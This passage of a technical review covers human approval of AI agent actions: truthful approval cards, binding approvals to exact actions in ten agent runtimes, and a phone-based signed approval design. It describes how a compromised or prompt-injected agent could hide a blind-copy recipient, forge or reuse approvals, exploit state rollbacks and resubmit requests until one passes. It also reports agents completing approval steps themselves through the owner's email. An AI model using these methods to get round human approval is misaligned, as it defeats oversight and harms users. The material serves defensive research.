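This gives the browser version a working trusted path, which Weng only assumed. The browser version also needs no list of trusted tools, because it asks for approval only at submissions and similar steps, and most tasks have just one such step.

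The card still shows the software's interpretation of the action. The software recognises a payee partly by the form field's name, which the page's author chooses, so an unfamiliar field name could leave the recipient line empty. The card also can't show what the website's server does with a request, because the browser has access only to the request itself. Irshad and colleagues acknowledge that information can leak through the address the agent visits, since the software doesn't require approval just to open a page.

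The evaluation of the card used 24 scenarios, 13 of them attacks, and five models, with a separate run on GPT-4.1. Over 293 trials with the five models, attacks succeeded 78% of the time without any prompt, 72% with a prompt based on the page's label, and never with the card. Agents completed 78% of the legitimate tasks with the card, which required 0.94 prompts per task, and 80% without a prompt. The paper gives the models' success rates without a prompt as 68% to 100% in one place and 80% to 100% in another, and the results table supports the wider range. Near the end, the paper also mentions ten scenarios instead of 24.

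The test used a simple rule in place of a human user. With the card, the rule denied every action that carried a warning, so software could have blocked the same actions without asking anyone. The 0% therefore shows that steps 3 and 5 caught every attack in a set the researchers had designed, much like Weng's result on his own cases. It isn't evidence that people would read the card and refuse. The comparison with the label-based prompt is also less clean than the researchers claim, because the simulated user followed a different rule there, denying an action only if its description was alarming and didn't fit the task.

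### Whether people understand a truthful prompt

Kodathala and colleagues tested a trusted card with language models as approvers, but evidence about people has to come from elsewhere.

People can approve a harmful action even when its details are shown accurately. In *An Experimental Investigation of the Usability of Transaction Authorization*, AlZomai, Alfayyadh and colleagues had participants use a simulated online bank that texted a confirmation code and the destination account number to their phones. When the researchers altered the account number, the text message showed the altered one. Participants only had to compare two numbers, but iTnews' *Web banking risk down to human error* reports that changes to five or more digits still succeeded in 21% of cases, and a change to one digit in 61%. Similarly, most of the paid testers in Anthropic's auto mode study approved a dangerous command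 that was in plain view.

The closest study to the agent case dates from November 2026. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, gave 80 volunteers 12 approval requests each, half of them unsafe. Each volunteer saw one of four kinds of prompt:

| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Comprehension score | Median time |
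|---|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 57.1% | 16.3 s |
| The exact arguments as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 67.9% | 23.4 s |
| Also the user's original restriction and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 76.7% | 38.6 s |
| The same facts, arranged around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 81.7% | 33.2 s |

The second row is the nearest to what Consent Integrity offers, and people with that prompt approved 43.3% of the unsafe requests. Poor comprehension does not explain all of these approvals, because in two thirds of the unsafe cases the request itself looked fine and the problem lay in an earlier step. In one example, the user allows an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. The agent copies raw invoice rows into `report.csv` and later asks to send that file to the auditor. The prompt truthfully shows the tool, the file name and the recipient, but the user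 cannot tell from these what is in the file. Weng's file history records where a file came from, but it is used to judge whether code is safe to run. His list of security facts would include the transfer and its destination, but not the user's rule about totals.

In the other third, the problem was visible in the request, for example because the user had prohibited that recipient. Participants still approved 10 of 40 such requests when the screen showed the restriction and the full log, and 7 of 40 with the consequence-based prompt. These numbers are small, but they are the best available indication of how often people approve such requests when they have all the facts.

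The consequence-based prompt states the connection ("The attachment was built from raw invoice rows") and leaves the reader to decide whether this breaks the restriction. After adjustment for differences between participants and scenarios, it reduced unsafe approvals by 7.9 percentage points compared with the log, with a 95% interval from a 19.7-point reduction to a 3.8-point increase. The benefit of arranging the facts is therefore plausible but unproven, and supplying them at all produced the larger drop. The best prompt also took about 17 seconds longer per decision than the short description, or about 11 minutes over forty prompts.

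All of these figures may be optimistic, because the volunteers knew they were reviewing requests and half the requests were bad. When nearly every prompt is harmless, people get used to approving, and Hossain and colleagues expect that habit to become the main risk. They also cite work by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues in which a display helped people find an agent's errors faster but also made them more confident when they were wrong.

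A sentence about an action's consequences is useful only if it is correct, and it comes from yet another analyser. In a separate test, the software that tracks the files missed seven of 120 violations and returned "unknown" for six more. When the researchers withheld part of the event record, it detected 64% of the violations that depended on earlier steps, down from 86%, and blocking every "unknown" cut the share of harmless tasks completed to 77%. They suggest passing such cases to the person instead and stating what evidence is missing. That would let more legitimate work continue, if the cases are rare enough that people keep reading them.

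## Ten agent runtimes: tying an approval to the exact action

A programmer who reads an accurate prompt, understands it and says yes is approving one action, but the software may record a much broader approval. Suppose she approves a payment of 20 euros to a print shop, and the software records only "run approved". Nothing in that record stops the agent from paying 2,000 euros, paying somebody else, or paying the same 20 euros twice, though she agreed to none of these.

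There is often plenty of time for this to go wrong, because an agent that needs approval saves its state and stops, and a different process may resume it hours later. Until then, the payment is just text in a database. Developers usually get the code for pausing and resuming from an agent runtime, a library that supplies the harness for the agents they build, so it matters what the runtime stores when somebody approves an action.

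### Binding a payment of 20 euros

Binding takes five steps:

1. **Write the action in canonical form.** Two programs can write the same payment with the fields in a different order, with extra spaces, or with 20.0 instead of 20. A canonical form allows only one spelling. Under the JSON Canonicalization Scheme, a published specification, the payment becomes `{"amount":20,"currency":"EUR","payee":"shop-17","tool":"pay"}`.
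2. **Compute its digest.** The usual function, SHA-256, turns the text into 64 hexadecimal characters. If the amount changes to 21, the digest comes out completely different.
3. **Store the digest with the decision**, along with an identifier for the approval, the person's name and an expiry time.
4. **Compare at execution.** The runtime computes the digest of the action it is about to run and refuses if it differs from the stored one.
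5. **Use the approval once.** The runtime marks the identifier as used and refuses it from then on.

If *a* is the approved action, *a′* the one about to run, C the canonical form and H the digest function, step 4 requires

`H(C(a′)) = H(C(a))`

Nobody knows how to find two texts with the same SHA-256 digest, so in practice the condition holds only if C(*a′*) and C(*a*) are the same text. The check therefore detects a change to the action only if the change alters the canonical form. If C leaves out the payment's reference line, that line can change after approval and the condition will still hold.

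Fatmi's *Faramesh* (2026), a proposed control layer for agents, aims for a canonical form in which all actions with the same meaning look identical across frameworks and protocols. That is realistic for a payment with four fields but impossible in general for shell commands, because software can't always tell whether two scripts do the same thing. If the canonical form removes too many differences, the runtime can let through an action that nobody approved. This could happen if it lower-cases every name on a system where `Build` and `build` are separate folders. Keeping too many differences only makes the runtime ask for approval again unnecessarily, so the canonical form should keep any difference that might matter.

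The idea comes from payments. As Kodathala and colleagues explain, European rules from 2018 require "dynamic linking" for remote payments. The payer must see the amount and the payee while confirming, the confirmation code must be linked to both, and changing either must invalidate the code. Before that, a thief who obtained a code could have used it to confirm a payment of his own. Two fields are enough for a bank transfer, but an email also has CC recipients, body text and attachments, so for agents the digest has to cover every argument.

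### Using the approval once, and in time

Limiting an approval to a single use is hard because runtimes save copies of their state to recover from crashes. Suppose a copy saved at noon contains the approved 20-euro payment, not yet made. The runtime makes the payment at 12:01, the server fails at 12:05, and an operator restores the noon copy. If the only record that the approval was used is inside the state, restoring the copy erases it, and the runtime pays another 20 euros. This can happen without an attacker, and a digest check won't prevent it because the second payment still matches the approved digest.

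The list of used approvals therefore has to live somewhere that a rollback doesn't touch. The check and the mark also have to happen together:

```
execute(id, action):
    in one indivisible step:
        refuse unless approval id says yes and has not expired
        refuse unless digest(canonical(action)) = stored digest
        refuse if id is already used
        mark id as used
    run the action
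```

Without the indivisible step, two processes could both find the approval unused and both pay. Because the runtime marks the approval as used before paying, a crash between the last two lines uses up the approval without making the payment, and the runtime has to ask the programmer again. The opposite order risks paying twice, which is worse. If the payment service ignores repeated requests with the same identifier, the runtime can simply retry.

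A matching digest doesn't show that the action still makes sense. Slides on authorisation from the University of Texas at Austin describe approvals that expire after 15 minutes and a check of the circumstances immediately before execution. In their example, someone approves a change to a student's quiz while the quiz is unpublished and has no attempts. The software checks both facts again before it acts, and if either has changed, it stops and prepares a new request. In the print shop example, the software might check that the invoice is still unpaid.

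### What the audit tested

In October 2026, Kodathala and colleagues audited the approval steps of ten runtimes for these properties. They ran nine of them with a stub model, which returns prepared tool calls instead of generating them, so the results depended on the runtime alone. The tenth, OpenClaw, needs a real model for its main loop, so they read its released code. CrewAI and AutoGen each have a general way to ask for human input as well as a dedicated approval step, and the researchers rated these separately, which makes twelve rows.

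The audit tested whether anyone other than the approver could change an action after it was approved. Edits the approver made before approving didn't count against a runtime. A runtime passed on binding if neither a party able to resume the paused run nor one able to write to the stored state could change what executed. It got a partial mark if it resisted only the first party, and failed if it didn't resist the first. To test whether an approval worked only once, the researchers tried each one again for the same call, for a different call, and after rolling back the run's state.

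| Runtime and version | Only the approved action runs | One approval, one execution |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Agents SDK 0.23.1 | Pass | Fails after a rollback |
| AutoGen AgentChat 0.7.5, code approval | Pass | Pass |
| MCP Python SDK 2.3.0 | Pass | Not applicable (judgment) |
| Google ADK 2.12.0 | Partial | Fails after a rollback |
| LangGraph 1.2.15 | Fail | Fails after a rollback |
| Agno 3.1.3 | Fail | Fails after a rollback |
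| Pydantic AI 2.56.0 | Fail | Fails after a rollback |
| CrewAI 1.15.27, tool hook | Fail, low severity | Pass |
| OpenClaw 2026.10.3 | Partial (judgment) | Partial (judgment) |
| CrewAI and AutoGen, general human input (two rows) | Not applicable (judgment) | Not applicable (judgment) |
| smolagents 1.26.0 | No approval mechanism | No approval mechanism |

Of the eight rows where the researchers could measure binding, three passed, one partly passed and four failed. In five rows, a rollback let one approval take effect twice, because the approval had no single-use value or expiry of its own. The two dedicated steps in CrewAI and AutoGen avoided this by requesting a new approval for every call.

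The three passes aren't equally strong. The OpenAI library ties each call's identifier to one canonical set of arguments and rejects a resumed run if the arguments differ. AutoGen runs exactly the code that the person approved. The MCP library passes because the arguments never leave the server, so nobody on the client's side can alter them. But it sent identical questions for payments of 10 and 10,000, so the user's "accept" isn't tied to either payment. On a stricter reading, which requires the person's approval to be tied to a specific action, only two of the eight rows pass.

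Kodathala and colleagues marked 32 of the 72 cells in their full table as judgments from source code or documentation and left them out of their counts. These include every rating for truthful display and for verifiable records. The judgments deserve some caution. The researchers write that OpenClaw's "allow always" grants depend on the command's exact arguments and working directory, but OpenClaw's documentation describes saved entries that by default allow a program to run with any arguments. They also failed nearly every runtime on keeping the approval out of the agent's reach, but these runtimes fail by definition because their approval code runs in the agent's own process.

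The audit leaves out Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex CLI and the code editor Cursor. The researchers wrote manual test procedures for these proprietary products but didn't run them, so the audit doesn't show whether their approvals are bound to the exact action.

By the researchers' reading, no runtime produces an approval record that an outsider could verify. The runtimes store approvals as unsigned flags, which anyone with access to the database could have set. If the programmer later denies having approved the payment, her company can show only its own record that she did. *Authorization Receipts for High-Risk Agent Actions* (Schrock, 2026) proposes a receipt that combines the action's digest with a signature from a key only the approver holds. The paper is an individual proposal to the body that sets internet standards, not a standard. An earlier version, *EP Authorization Receipts* (2026),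 concedes that a receipt checked offline can't prove an approval was used only once, because another system may have accepted the same approval. Proving single use requires a shared list of used approvals, as did solving the rollback problem.

### Fixes since the tests

Agno is the only runtime the researchers tested in several releases. In 3.0.9 and 3.0.10, repeating an approved call executed it again. In 3.1.3, the call executes only once, though a rollback still defeats this protection. In all three releases, the action could change between approval and execution, although an earlier public disclosure had listed 3.0.9 as the last affected version.

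According to Agno's *Render autonomous team tasks in real time with structured streaming events* (2026), the release notes for v2.5.6 in March, only authorised users can continue a paused run that needs an administrator's approval. This helps confirm that the right person is involved, but an authorised user, or a faulty program acting for one, can still resume the run with a different payment in it.

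The audit's results will soon be out of date. OpenAI released three further versions of its library between 15 October and 24 November (OpenAI, 2026), so the pass for 0.23.1 already applies to an old release. Kodathala and colleagues didn't contact the maintainers of the projects they criticised, so the maintainers are less likely to respond promptly to the findings.

### Designs that bind more

**The OpenAI Agents SDK** is an ordinary runtime that gets most of this right. OpenAI's *Human-in-the-loop*, the guide to the library's JavaScript version, describes a separate decision for each pending call. If the agent asks to pay the print shop and to cancel an order, the programmer can approve the first and leave the second waiting. OpenAI's *Running agents* also tells developers to resume the paused run after an approval instead of starting a new user turn. The harness therefore receives the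 answer as a decision about a particular call, and the model doesn't have to work out from the transcript what "yes" referred to.

The same guide also describes `alwaysApprove`, a much broader answer that approves a tool for the rest of the run. For a payment tool, that covers a payment of 2,000 euros as well as one of 20. The library stores this answer in the saved state, so it survives a pause. One approval can also cover a batch of mouse and keyboard actions. These features are reasonable, but a developer who uses them accepts a wider permission, within which binding gives no protection.

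**Microsoft's action-bound approval design** was the strongest third-party design that Kodathala and colleagues tested. It is part of the open-source Agent Governance Toolkit, and Microsoft's developers adopted it in June 2026 as decision record ADR 0030. Its digest covers the whole action. When the researchers changed an action after approval, the toolkit rejected it with an error identifying the mismatch, and it accepted each approval only once. A language model's recommendation can't satisfy a step that requires a human, which rules out one kind of forged approval.

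The researchers found a flaw in the toolkit's canonical form. The toolkit writes decimal numbers as Python does, so the decimal number twenty becomes `20.0`, where the published scheme has `20`. Three of the five sample numbers would therefore produce a different digest in a checker written in another programming language. The checker wouldn't accept a false approval because of this mistake, but it would refuse valid ones, which could stop legitimate payments. The design also relies on the surrounding application to limit the number of requests.

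Microsoft (2026) presents its Agent Framework as a way to build agents and the toolkit as a companion for governing them. Developers who install only the framework don't get the toolkit's protection.

**Google's Agent Payments Protocol** ties purchases to mandates, which are signed statements of what the user allows. In version 0.2.0, its checks rejected every altered payment the researchers tried. The amount is a single whole number in a fixed field, so no second field can offset it. The checks match the payee by the merchant's identifier, so a misleading name can't redirect the money. The sample display is weaker because it shows only the merchant's name.

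The protocol also supports open mandates for purchases while the user is away. The audit found that it binds each of these payments correctly, but the developer's application has to keep track of the total. Suppose the programmer allows up to 30 euros in total and the agent makes two payments of 20 euros. Each is within the budget, so both go through unless the application stores what the agent has already spent and passes it to the check.

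### Lost approvals and ignored refusals

Preventing the wrong action is only half of what an approval should do. Deng, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable Authorization for LLM Agents*, published in November, test two obligations: rejected work must not happen, and approved work must get done if it is still possible and its conditions still hold. They define the work still owed at any moment as

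`pending = actions allowed by the latest decision − actions already completed`

The word "latest" matters because people change their minds. In tests with banking tools on Agno 3.1.12, a newer release than the audited one, the user approved a transfer, then withdrew that approval and approved another transfer. With each of three models, the runtime executed the withdrawn transfer in all four cases, before processing the new message. In another four cases per model, the user approved a transfer only if a certain reserve stayed in the account. Another payment then used up the reserve, but the runtime still executed the transfer.

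Comparing digests would have caught neither fault, because the transfer matched the one the user had approved character for character. To stop it, a runtime has to cancel the old approval when the user withdraws it and check her condition again just before the transfer. The condition can also be part of the canonical form, so that she approves "pay 20 if 500 remains" and the payment code has to enforce it.

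Two other runtimes failed to carry out some approved actions. In Google ADK 2.14.0, when the user approved two order cancellations and the application returned both answers together, only one cancellation happened. This occurred in all three tasks tested with each model. When the application sent the answers separately, both cancellations went through. CrewAI 1.15.37 recorded approvals correctly but failed to resume 336 of 672 approved steps after certain pauses. Deng and colleagues repaired its scheduling code in a copy, and all 672 then completed. An approved cancellation that never happens can cost as much as an unauthorised order.

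LangGraph completed every valid control case in this study, although it had failed on binding in October. A runtime can reliably carry out whatever is in its state without detecting that someone has changed that state.

The clearest failures came from n8n, a platform for building automated workflows from ready-made blocks. Deng and colleagues compared what happened after "Approve" and "Reject" in 59 public workflows. In four, the protected action went ahead after a rejection. Three never checked the person's answer, and went on to send a reply to a customer, order a video and publish a social media post. The fourth followed its rejection path correctly but then wrote "Approved" into the record, an error fixed by changing that word to "Pending".

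Four of 59 workflows is 6.8%, with a 95% interval from 2.7% to 16.2%. The researchers picked workflows whose approval paths they could interpret, so the rate may not hold for n8n in general. The runtime tests show that particular mechanisms fail, but they don't measure how often this happens in use. For instance, CrewAI's 672 approvals come from only 42 original requests.

### Who should add the checks

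Developers of these runtimes could reply that a library provides a pause and the application built on it should decide what an approval means. They would be partly right. Kodathala and colleagues accept that a team can close several of the gaps by storing approvals with single-use values and resuming runs only from a trusted service. Developers of a general library also can't know that an invoice must still be unpaid, or where a company keeps records that survive a rollback.

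But integrators make mistakes too. Those in the n8n workflows are basic, while TYPO3's *ADR-132* (2026), a design decision from August for an agent component of the web publishing system TYPO3, describes a subtler one. If the software couldn't save the record of an approval, it logged a warning and carried on, so a destructive action could run with no record of who had approved it. The component already treated a failure to record the action itself as fatal, but the developers hadn't applied that rule to approvals. The same decision also replaced the project's earlier method of binding an approval to what the person had reviewed.

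The runtime can compare digests without application-specific information, because it has the tool's name and arguments both when it requests approval and when it executes the call. Computing a digest takes negligible time, and it makes little sense for every team to write this check separately. By default, the runtime should bind every approval to all the arguments, refuse on a mismatch, and treat a missing, expired or used approval as a denial. If the approver edits the amount, the runtime should compute a new digest from the edited payment. The application then has to supply only what the runtime lacks, mainly the conditions to check again and a safe place to store the list of used approvals. Without such a place, the runtime should request approval again after a rollback.

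Some developers will want broader approvals, and a batch job that renames 400 files shouldn't need 400 answers. Developers should have to request a broader approval explicitly in their code and set a limit on its scope, and the prompt should tell the person what it covers. The stored record should describe it as approval of a batch or a run, so that nobody later mistakes it for consent to each action.

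## Agent Step-Up: a signed approval on the user's phone

In nearly all the audited runtimes, the code that asks for approval runs in the same process as the agent, so an agent that takes over that process can forge the programmer's approval. Comparing digests won't expose the forgery, because a digest identifies the action and not the person who approved it. Kodathala and colleagues therefore built Agent Step-Up, a reference design that moves the approval to a separate server, called the gateway, and the user's phone. "Step-up" is a security term for an extra check on risky transactions. The researchers wanted a defence with known properties to compare with other designs, and they claim no new cryptography.

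### When an approval counts as a second factor

Vendors often present approval prompts as the agent equivalent of two-factor login. A second factor helps only if stealing one factor brings a thief no closer to having the other. If someone types a password and a one-time code into the same fake login page, the thief gets both, so the two act as a single factor against that attack. Kodathala and colleagues apply this test to agents by asking whether a compromised agent could produce the approval. Even a cryptographic key fails the test if it is stored on the agent's computer.

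The formal version assumes that a compromised agent controls its context, its tools, the machine it runs on, every credential stored there, and every chat it can write to. The agent must still be unable to read or compute the approval, answer for the user, alter the trusted part of the prompt, or reuse an answer to approve a different action or repeat the same one. A typed "yes" in the agent's own chat fails because the agent can type there too. A one-time code sent to a phone also fails because it doesn't specify an action, so an agent that relays the code can attach it to any request.

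Breckenridge, Vilardell and colleagues (2026) proved a related result in *I-HITL*, published the same month. Their model has a person, a computer that the agent may control, and a service that checks whether the person approved a message. If everything the person sends passes through that computer, no protocol can accept all her genuine approvals and reject all false ones. A password doesn't help, since she has to type it into the computer, which can then attach it to another message. Something outside the agent's control has to take part, and it must be able to prove that it generated the key behind the approval. *I-HITL* also reports that, in tests of a commercial agent wallet, agents with access to the owner's email often completed the approval step themselves.

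### From the request to the sent email

Suppose the programmer asks her agent to email `report.txt` to her boss. Agent Step-Up handles the request in seven steps:

1. The agent sends the tool call to the gateway and may add an explanation. It holds only a session token, while the gateway holds the credentials for sending mail.
2. The gateway writes the action in canonical form and computes its digest. This form includes the tool, every argument and recipient, the session and an expiry time. It excludes the agent's explanation.
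3. A policy decides whether to allow the action, refuse it or ask. If the answer is "ask", the gateway stores the action and gives the agent only an identifier.
4. The programmer opens the approval page on her phone. The page comes straight from the gateway and shows a card built from the stored action.
5. If she agrees, she confirms with a fingerprint, her face or a PIN, and a passkey on the phone signs a challenge that includes the digest.
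6. The gateway checks the signature and keeps it as a receipt.
7. The agent repeats its request with the identifier. The gateway marks the approval as used and runs the action it stored in step 3.

If the agent sends its arguments again in step 7 and they differ from the stored ones, the gateway refuses and sends nothing.

The sample policy requires approval for first-time recipients, large amounts and destructive actions. It also requires approval once a user's agents have taken five actions other than reads, or moved 200 dollars, within ten minutes. This keeps an agent from avoiding approval by splitting one large payment into many small ones. On a laptop, the gateway takes about 3.5 milliseconds to process a request that needs approval, so nearly all the delay is the time the person takes to respond.

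She can also tick "allow similar", which creates a limited permission for the rest of the session. Recipients, accounts and file paths stay fixed, but the amount may vary up to a cap.

### What the passkey signs and who shows it

A passkey is a pair of cryptographic keys. An authenticator, such as a secure component in a phone or a small USB device, holds the private key, and the website receives the public one. At login, the website sends a random challenge, the authenticator signs it, and the website checks the signature with the public key. According to *State of Passkey Authentication in the Wild* (2026), each passkey belongs to one site, so the authenticator will not sign for a look-alike web address.

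Agent Step-Up computes the challenge from the action:

`c = H(C({tag, digest, approval_id, nonce, grant_digest}))`

Here C is the canonical form and H is the digest function. The tag identifies the protocol version, the nonce is a random value used once, and the last field is empty unless she ticked "allow similar". Naming the fields prevents one signature from being valid for two different approvals. If the gateway only joined the values together, an identifier 12 followed by 3 would produce the same text as 1 followed by 23.

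The phone's browser shows the card, and the authenticator only asks for the fingerprint. According to W3C's *Web Authentication* (2026), the web's technical standard for passkeys, the browser sends the authenticator only a hash of the data to be signed, which saves bandwidth and processing. Nobody can turn a hash back into an email, so the authenticator has no email to display. The programmer depends on the gateway's page to pair the card she reads with the right challenge.

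*How many FIDO protocols are needed?* (2021) describes an older protocol, FIDO UAF, in which the server could send the text of a transaction and the signed reply recorded whether the user had confirmed it on the authenticator's display. The web standard once supported transaction confirmation too, but a later version dropped it (Hackenjos, Wagner and colleagues, *FIDO2 With Two Displays*, 2022).

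W3C's *Secure Payment Confirmation* (2026), still a draft in July, restores part of this for payments. The browser shows the payment details in its own dialog, and the authenticator signs them. W3C says this already works in Chrome and Edge. It wouldn't help with the programmer's email, and the browser still controls the display.

### A recipient the description leaves out

Now suppose the agent is compromised. It emails the report to her boss as requested and adds a blind copy to another address. Its explanation is accurate except that it doesn't mention the copy. Kodathala and colleagues showed this request to 15 current language models acting as approvers, along with what the user had asked for:

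| | Agent's description | Card from the gateway |
|---|---|---|
| Recipients | `boss@example.test` | `boss@example.test` and `collector@example.test`, both in the title |
| Risk note | None | Two recipients |
| Agent's explanation | Fills the whole prompt | In a box marked untrusted |
| Models that approved | 15 of 15 | 0 of 15 |

One model approved the description because the action "matches the user's request exactly". It refused the card because the user had never asked for the second recipient. The models judged the description sensibly, and a careful person would have approved it too, because it didn't mention the copy.

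### Trials with simulated people

In a broader test, the researchers ran 27,108 scripted trials. They tested nine approval designs against a fully compromised agent in 28 scenarios, and the agent used one prepared technique in each scenario. The designs were versions of the same gateway with different protections removed. Software simulated the phone, and the researchers counted an attack as successful only if the mock mail, file and payment services' records showed the forbidden action.

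Programs also simulated the approver. One compared the whole card with what the user's task required. Another read only the prominent fields and missed differences at assumed rates, such as 20% for a changed name in an email address. Others simulated people who approve three requests in ten without reading, grow tired, or believe whatever the agent writes.

In four scenarios, the agent misused an approval the user had already given, for instance by changing the arguments or using the approval twice. All four attacks succeeded every time when the approval covered a whole session, and never succeeded against Agent Step-Up. These results follow from the design, so the trials mainly confirm that the code works.

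Misleading descriptions are a harder problem. The researchers made 609 pairs from AgentDojo, a public benchmark for prompt injection, each combining a user task with a planted instruction. In each pair, the agent requested the planted action while claiming to do the user's task. These attempts succeeded 54% of the time (95% interval 42% to 65%) when the card showed the agent's own description, and 3% of the time (0% to 11%) with the trusted card. All the successes with the trusted card were actions that the policy allowed without the user's approval, such as fetching a web page.

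The 3% is for the approver that compares the card with the task without error, an approver Kodathala and colleagues call better than any person. For the approver that believed the agent, the trusted card did not reduce successful attacks. They still succeeded 54% of the time because the card included the agent's explanation in its untrusted box. Removing the box cut this to 5%. A warning label on false text helps only people who heed it, which is a good reason to hide the explanation or leave it out.

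Leaving out parts of the action is riskier. When the description was honest and the approver read only prominent fields, a card showing only the payee and amount let through 20% of the planted actions, compared with 6% for the full card.

The extra checks didn't stop legitimate work. All 97 harmless AgentDojo tasks finished under every design that ties approval to the action, with an average of 0.75 prompts per task.

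### Language models as approvers

Some products already let a model approve actions, so tests with language models are useful in themselves as well as a substitute for tests with people. One example is auto mode, which Anthropic released as a preview in March 2026 and to all Claude Code users in July, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026).

Kodathala and colleagues tested 15 models from nine vendors on the blind copy, 22 other harmful requests, and 11 harmless near misses, such as a large payment that the user really had requested. Each model saw every request as the agent's description, as the trusted card, and as the card without the agent's explanation. Across 6,120 decisions, the models refused 30% of harmful requests when shown the description and 98% when shown the card. Refusal rates for individual models ranged from 13% to 52% with the description and from 90%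 to 100% with the card.

Part of this gap comes from the test material itself. The agent's text contained no sign of hidden recipients, false descriptions or padded commands, so the models caught none of these from the text and all of them on the card. When the text repeated a look-alike web address, the models refused 96% of the time without the card. The card worked least well (88%) when the agent had substituted a plausible value in plain view.

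The models also refused 16% of the harmless near misses when shown the card, compared with none when shown the description. Most of these refusals were an artefact of the test, in which the card displayed placeholders instead of real message text and the models objected that the user had asked for an actual report. Of the 103 refusals, 88 cited the placeholder, and without those the rate would be about 2%. The artefact does little to explain the high catch rate, because the models would still have caught 92% of the harmful cards if every refusal that cited a placeholder counted as a miss.

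Once these models had the card, removing the agent's explanation changed at most two of 34 decisions for any model. The set of requests is small and handmade, though, so text written to sway a particular model could have more effect.

Auto mode avoids that risk by not showing the agent's prose to its classifier. It misses 17% of actions that go beyond the user's instructions, partly because it is designed to interrupt the user less often. In Anthropic's tests, a fast first stage missed only 6.6% of these actions but wrongly blocked 8.5% of ordinary calls. A slower second stage therefore reviews everything the first stage blocks and releases nearly all of the wrongly blocked calls.

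Anthropic has since published results from outside testers. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, supplied attacks that Anthropic used to improve the classifier, then tested it again with new attacks that Anthropic had not seen. Across both sets, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. Trajectory Labs made 720 prompt injection attempts against each of three Claude models in auto mode, and none succeeded. That result is weak evidence of how well the classifier works, because only 0.09% of attempts succeeded against Anthropic's latest models even with permission checks switched off.

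Anthropic also graded real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't asked for occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users weren't assigned to a mode at random, so differences in their work may explain some of the gap.

### The proof and its three assumptions

Because trials cover only the attacks somebody thought to script, Kodathala and colleagues also checked the protocol with Tamarin, a program that searches a mathematical model of a protocol for any sequence of messages that breaks a stated property. In their model, the agent chooses every request and explanation, sees every reply and signature, and can send the gateway any message. The number of sessions is unlimited.

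The proof relies on three hypotheses:

- **Reading:** the user decides from the trusted fields of the card and not from the agent's explanation.
- **Registration:** only the person who holds the phone can register the user's first passkey.
- **Display:** the approval page shows the card that matches the challenge it gives the authenticator.

The main properties need different combinations of these:

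| What Tamarin verified | Hypotheses needed |
|---|---|
| An action runs only if the user approved exactly that action | All three |
| An action runs only if the user's authenticator signed its digest | Registration |
| One approval leads to at most one execution | None |
| An outsider with the public key accepts a receipt only if the user's authenticator signed it | Registration |

When the researchers removed any one hypothesis, Tamarin found an attack. Without the registration hypothesis, the agent can register its own passkey before the user does and then approve its own requests. The real gateway prevents this by requiring a one-time token sent to the user by another route.

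Without the reading hypothesis, the agent can describe a payment of 500 to a stranger as "send 5 to alice". If the user approves, her signature is valid for the payment of 500, which she did not intend to make.

The researchers checked 53 statements across seven models, including weaker designs that should fail, and every result was as expected. The proof covers the protocol but not the roughly 5,600 lines of gateway code. It also assumes that different actions produce different cards, which the researchers checked separately with an automated test. No proof can establish whether people read the card.

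### What the phone adds

One of the nine designs showed the same trusted card on the agent's own computer, with no phone and no signature. It matched Agent Step-Up in 137 of 140 scripted comparisons and in every AgentDojo test. The three differences came from "allow similar", an option only the phone version offered. It helped the approver who read the prominent fields. But for the approver who sometimes approved without reading, it raised one attack's success rate from 30% to 70%, because ticking it without reading also approved later actions.

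The second device thus added no measurable benefit in the trials, which could hardly have shown one because they compromised the agent but never the computer's display. The reasons to use the phone are that an agent might take over the whole computer, the situation Breckenridge and colleagues' proof covers, and that the phone provides a signed receipt. Kodathala and colleagues consider the phone worthwhile if the computer may be compromised or if someone will later have to show the approval to an outsider. For deleting a `build` folder, a trusted prompt on the computer's own screen is probably enough, provided the agent runs in a sandbox that can't reach the prompt.

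A passkey on the phone may also exist on the user's other devices, because W3C's specification allows passkeys to sync. If the programmer's passkey syncs to the laptop where her agent runs, the agent may be able to reach the key again. The authenticator's signed reply includes a flag for passkeys that can sync, so a gateway could reject them. Breckenridge and colleagues' prototype, Countersign, is stricter. Its phone app uses Apple's or Google's attestation service to certify the key.

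All these designs depend on the phone being secure, and Kodathala and colleagues exclude a compromised phone from their threat model. Hackenjos and colleagues consider phones too exposed to malware to be trusted this way. Their scheme requires the user to check each important transaction on two devices, which is more work, but an attacker has to control both devices to get a false transaction accepted.

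### Asking until somebody says yes

An agent whose request is refused can try again with a different one. In the scripted trials, the agent could make up to 30 harmful requests in one session. Without limits, it always got at least one past the approver that read only the prominent fields. Agent Step-Up allows one open card and six calls a minute per session, merges identical requests, and locks the agent out after three refusals. With these limits, the agent still succeeded in 45% to 60% of trials, depending on the policy. Each figure comes from only 20 trials, so the true rate under the default policy could be anywhere from 39% to 78%.

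A simplified calculation shows why limits help only so much. If a person wrongly approves a bad request with probability *p* and the agent gets *n* independent attempts, the chance that at least one succeeds is

`1 − (1 − p)ⁿ`

If each attempt has a 20% chance of success (*p*), the chance that at least one succeeds is 99.9% with 30 attempts and 49% with three. Limits reduce the number of attempts (*n*), but only a clearer card or a more attentive person reduces *p*.

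None of the seven runtimes that the researchers could test for this limited *n* either, and in five of them a single model turn opened 20 requests at once.

Kodathala and colleagues used simulated approvers, not real people. They assumed how often these approvers overlooked things, so the 45% to 60% is also an assumption.

### How real users answer

Anthropic first reported that Claude Code users accepted 93% of permission prompts, and by August 2026 they accepted 97%. A high rate doesn't prove carelessness, because most commands are harmless and an attentive user would approve them too. But the same users reject 39% of Claude's plans, which suggests that they do object when a decision seems worth their time. Most of Anthropic's paid testers approved a plainly dangerous command, which is stronger evidence of carelessness.

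Many users avoid permission prompts. In June 2026, about half of active terminal users had written a rule that allows shell commands, often one broad enough to allow any Python script. A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission prompts switched off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports about agents and their users' files, and finds that weak user review contributed to 105. Automatic approval was a factor in 80 of those cases and uninformative prompts in 31.

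The software practitioners interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described clicking through familiar prompts and sometimes skipping review when short of time. Products that learn from past approvals could easily misclassify this as a preference. If the programmer approved forty deletions because she was in a hurry, the software would register a preference for deletions.

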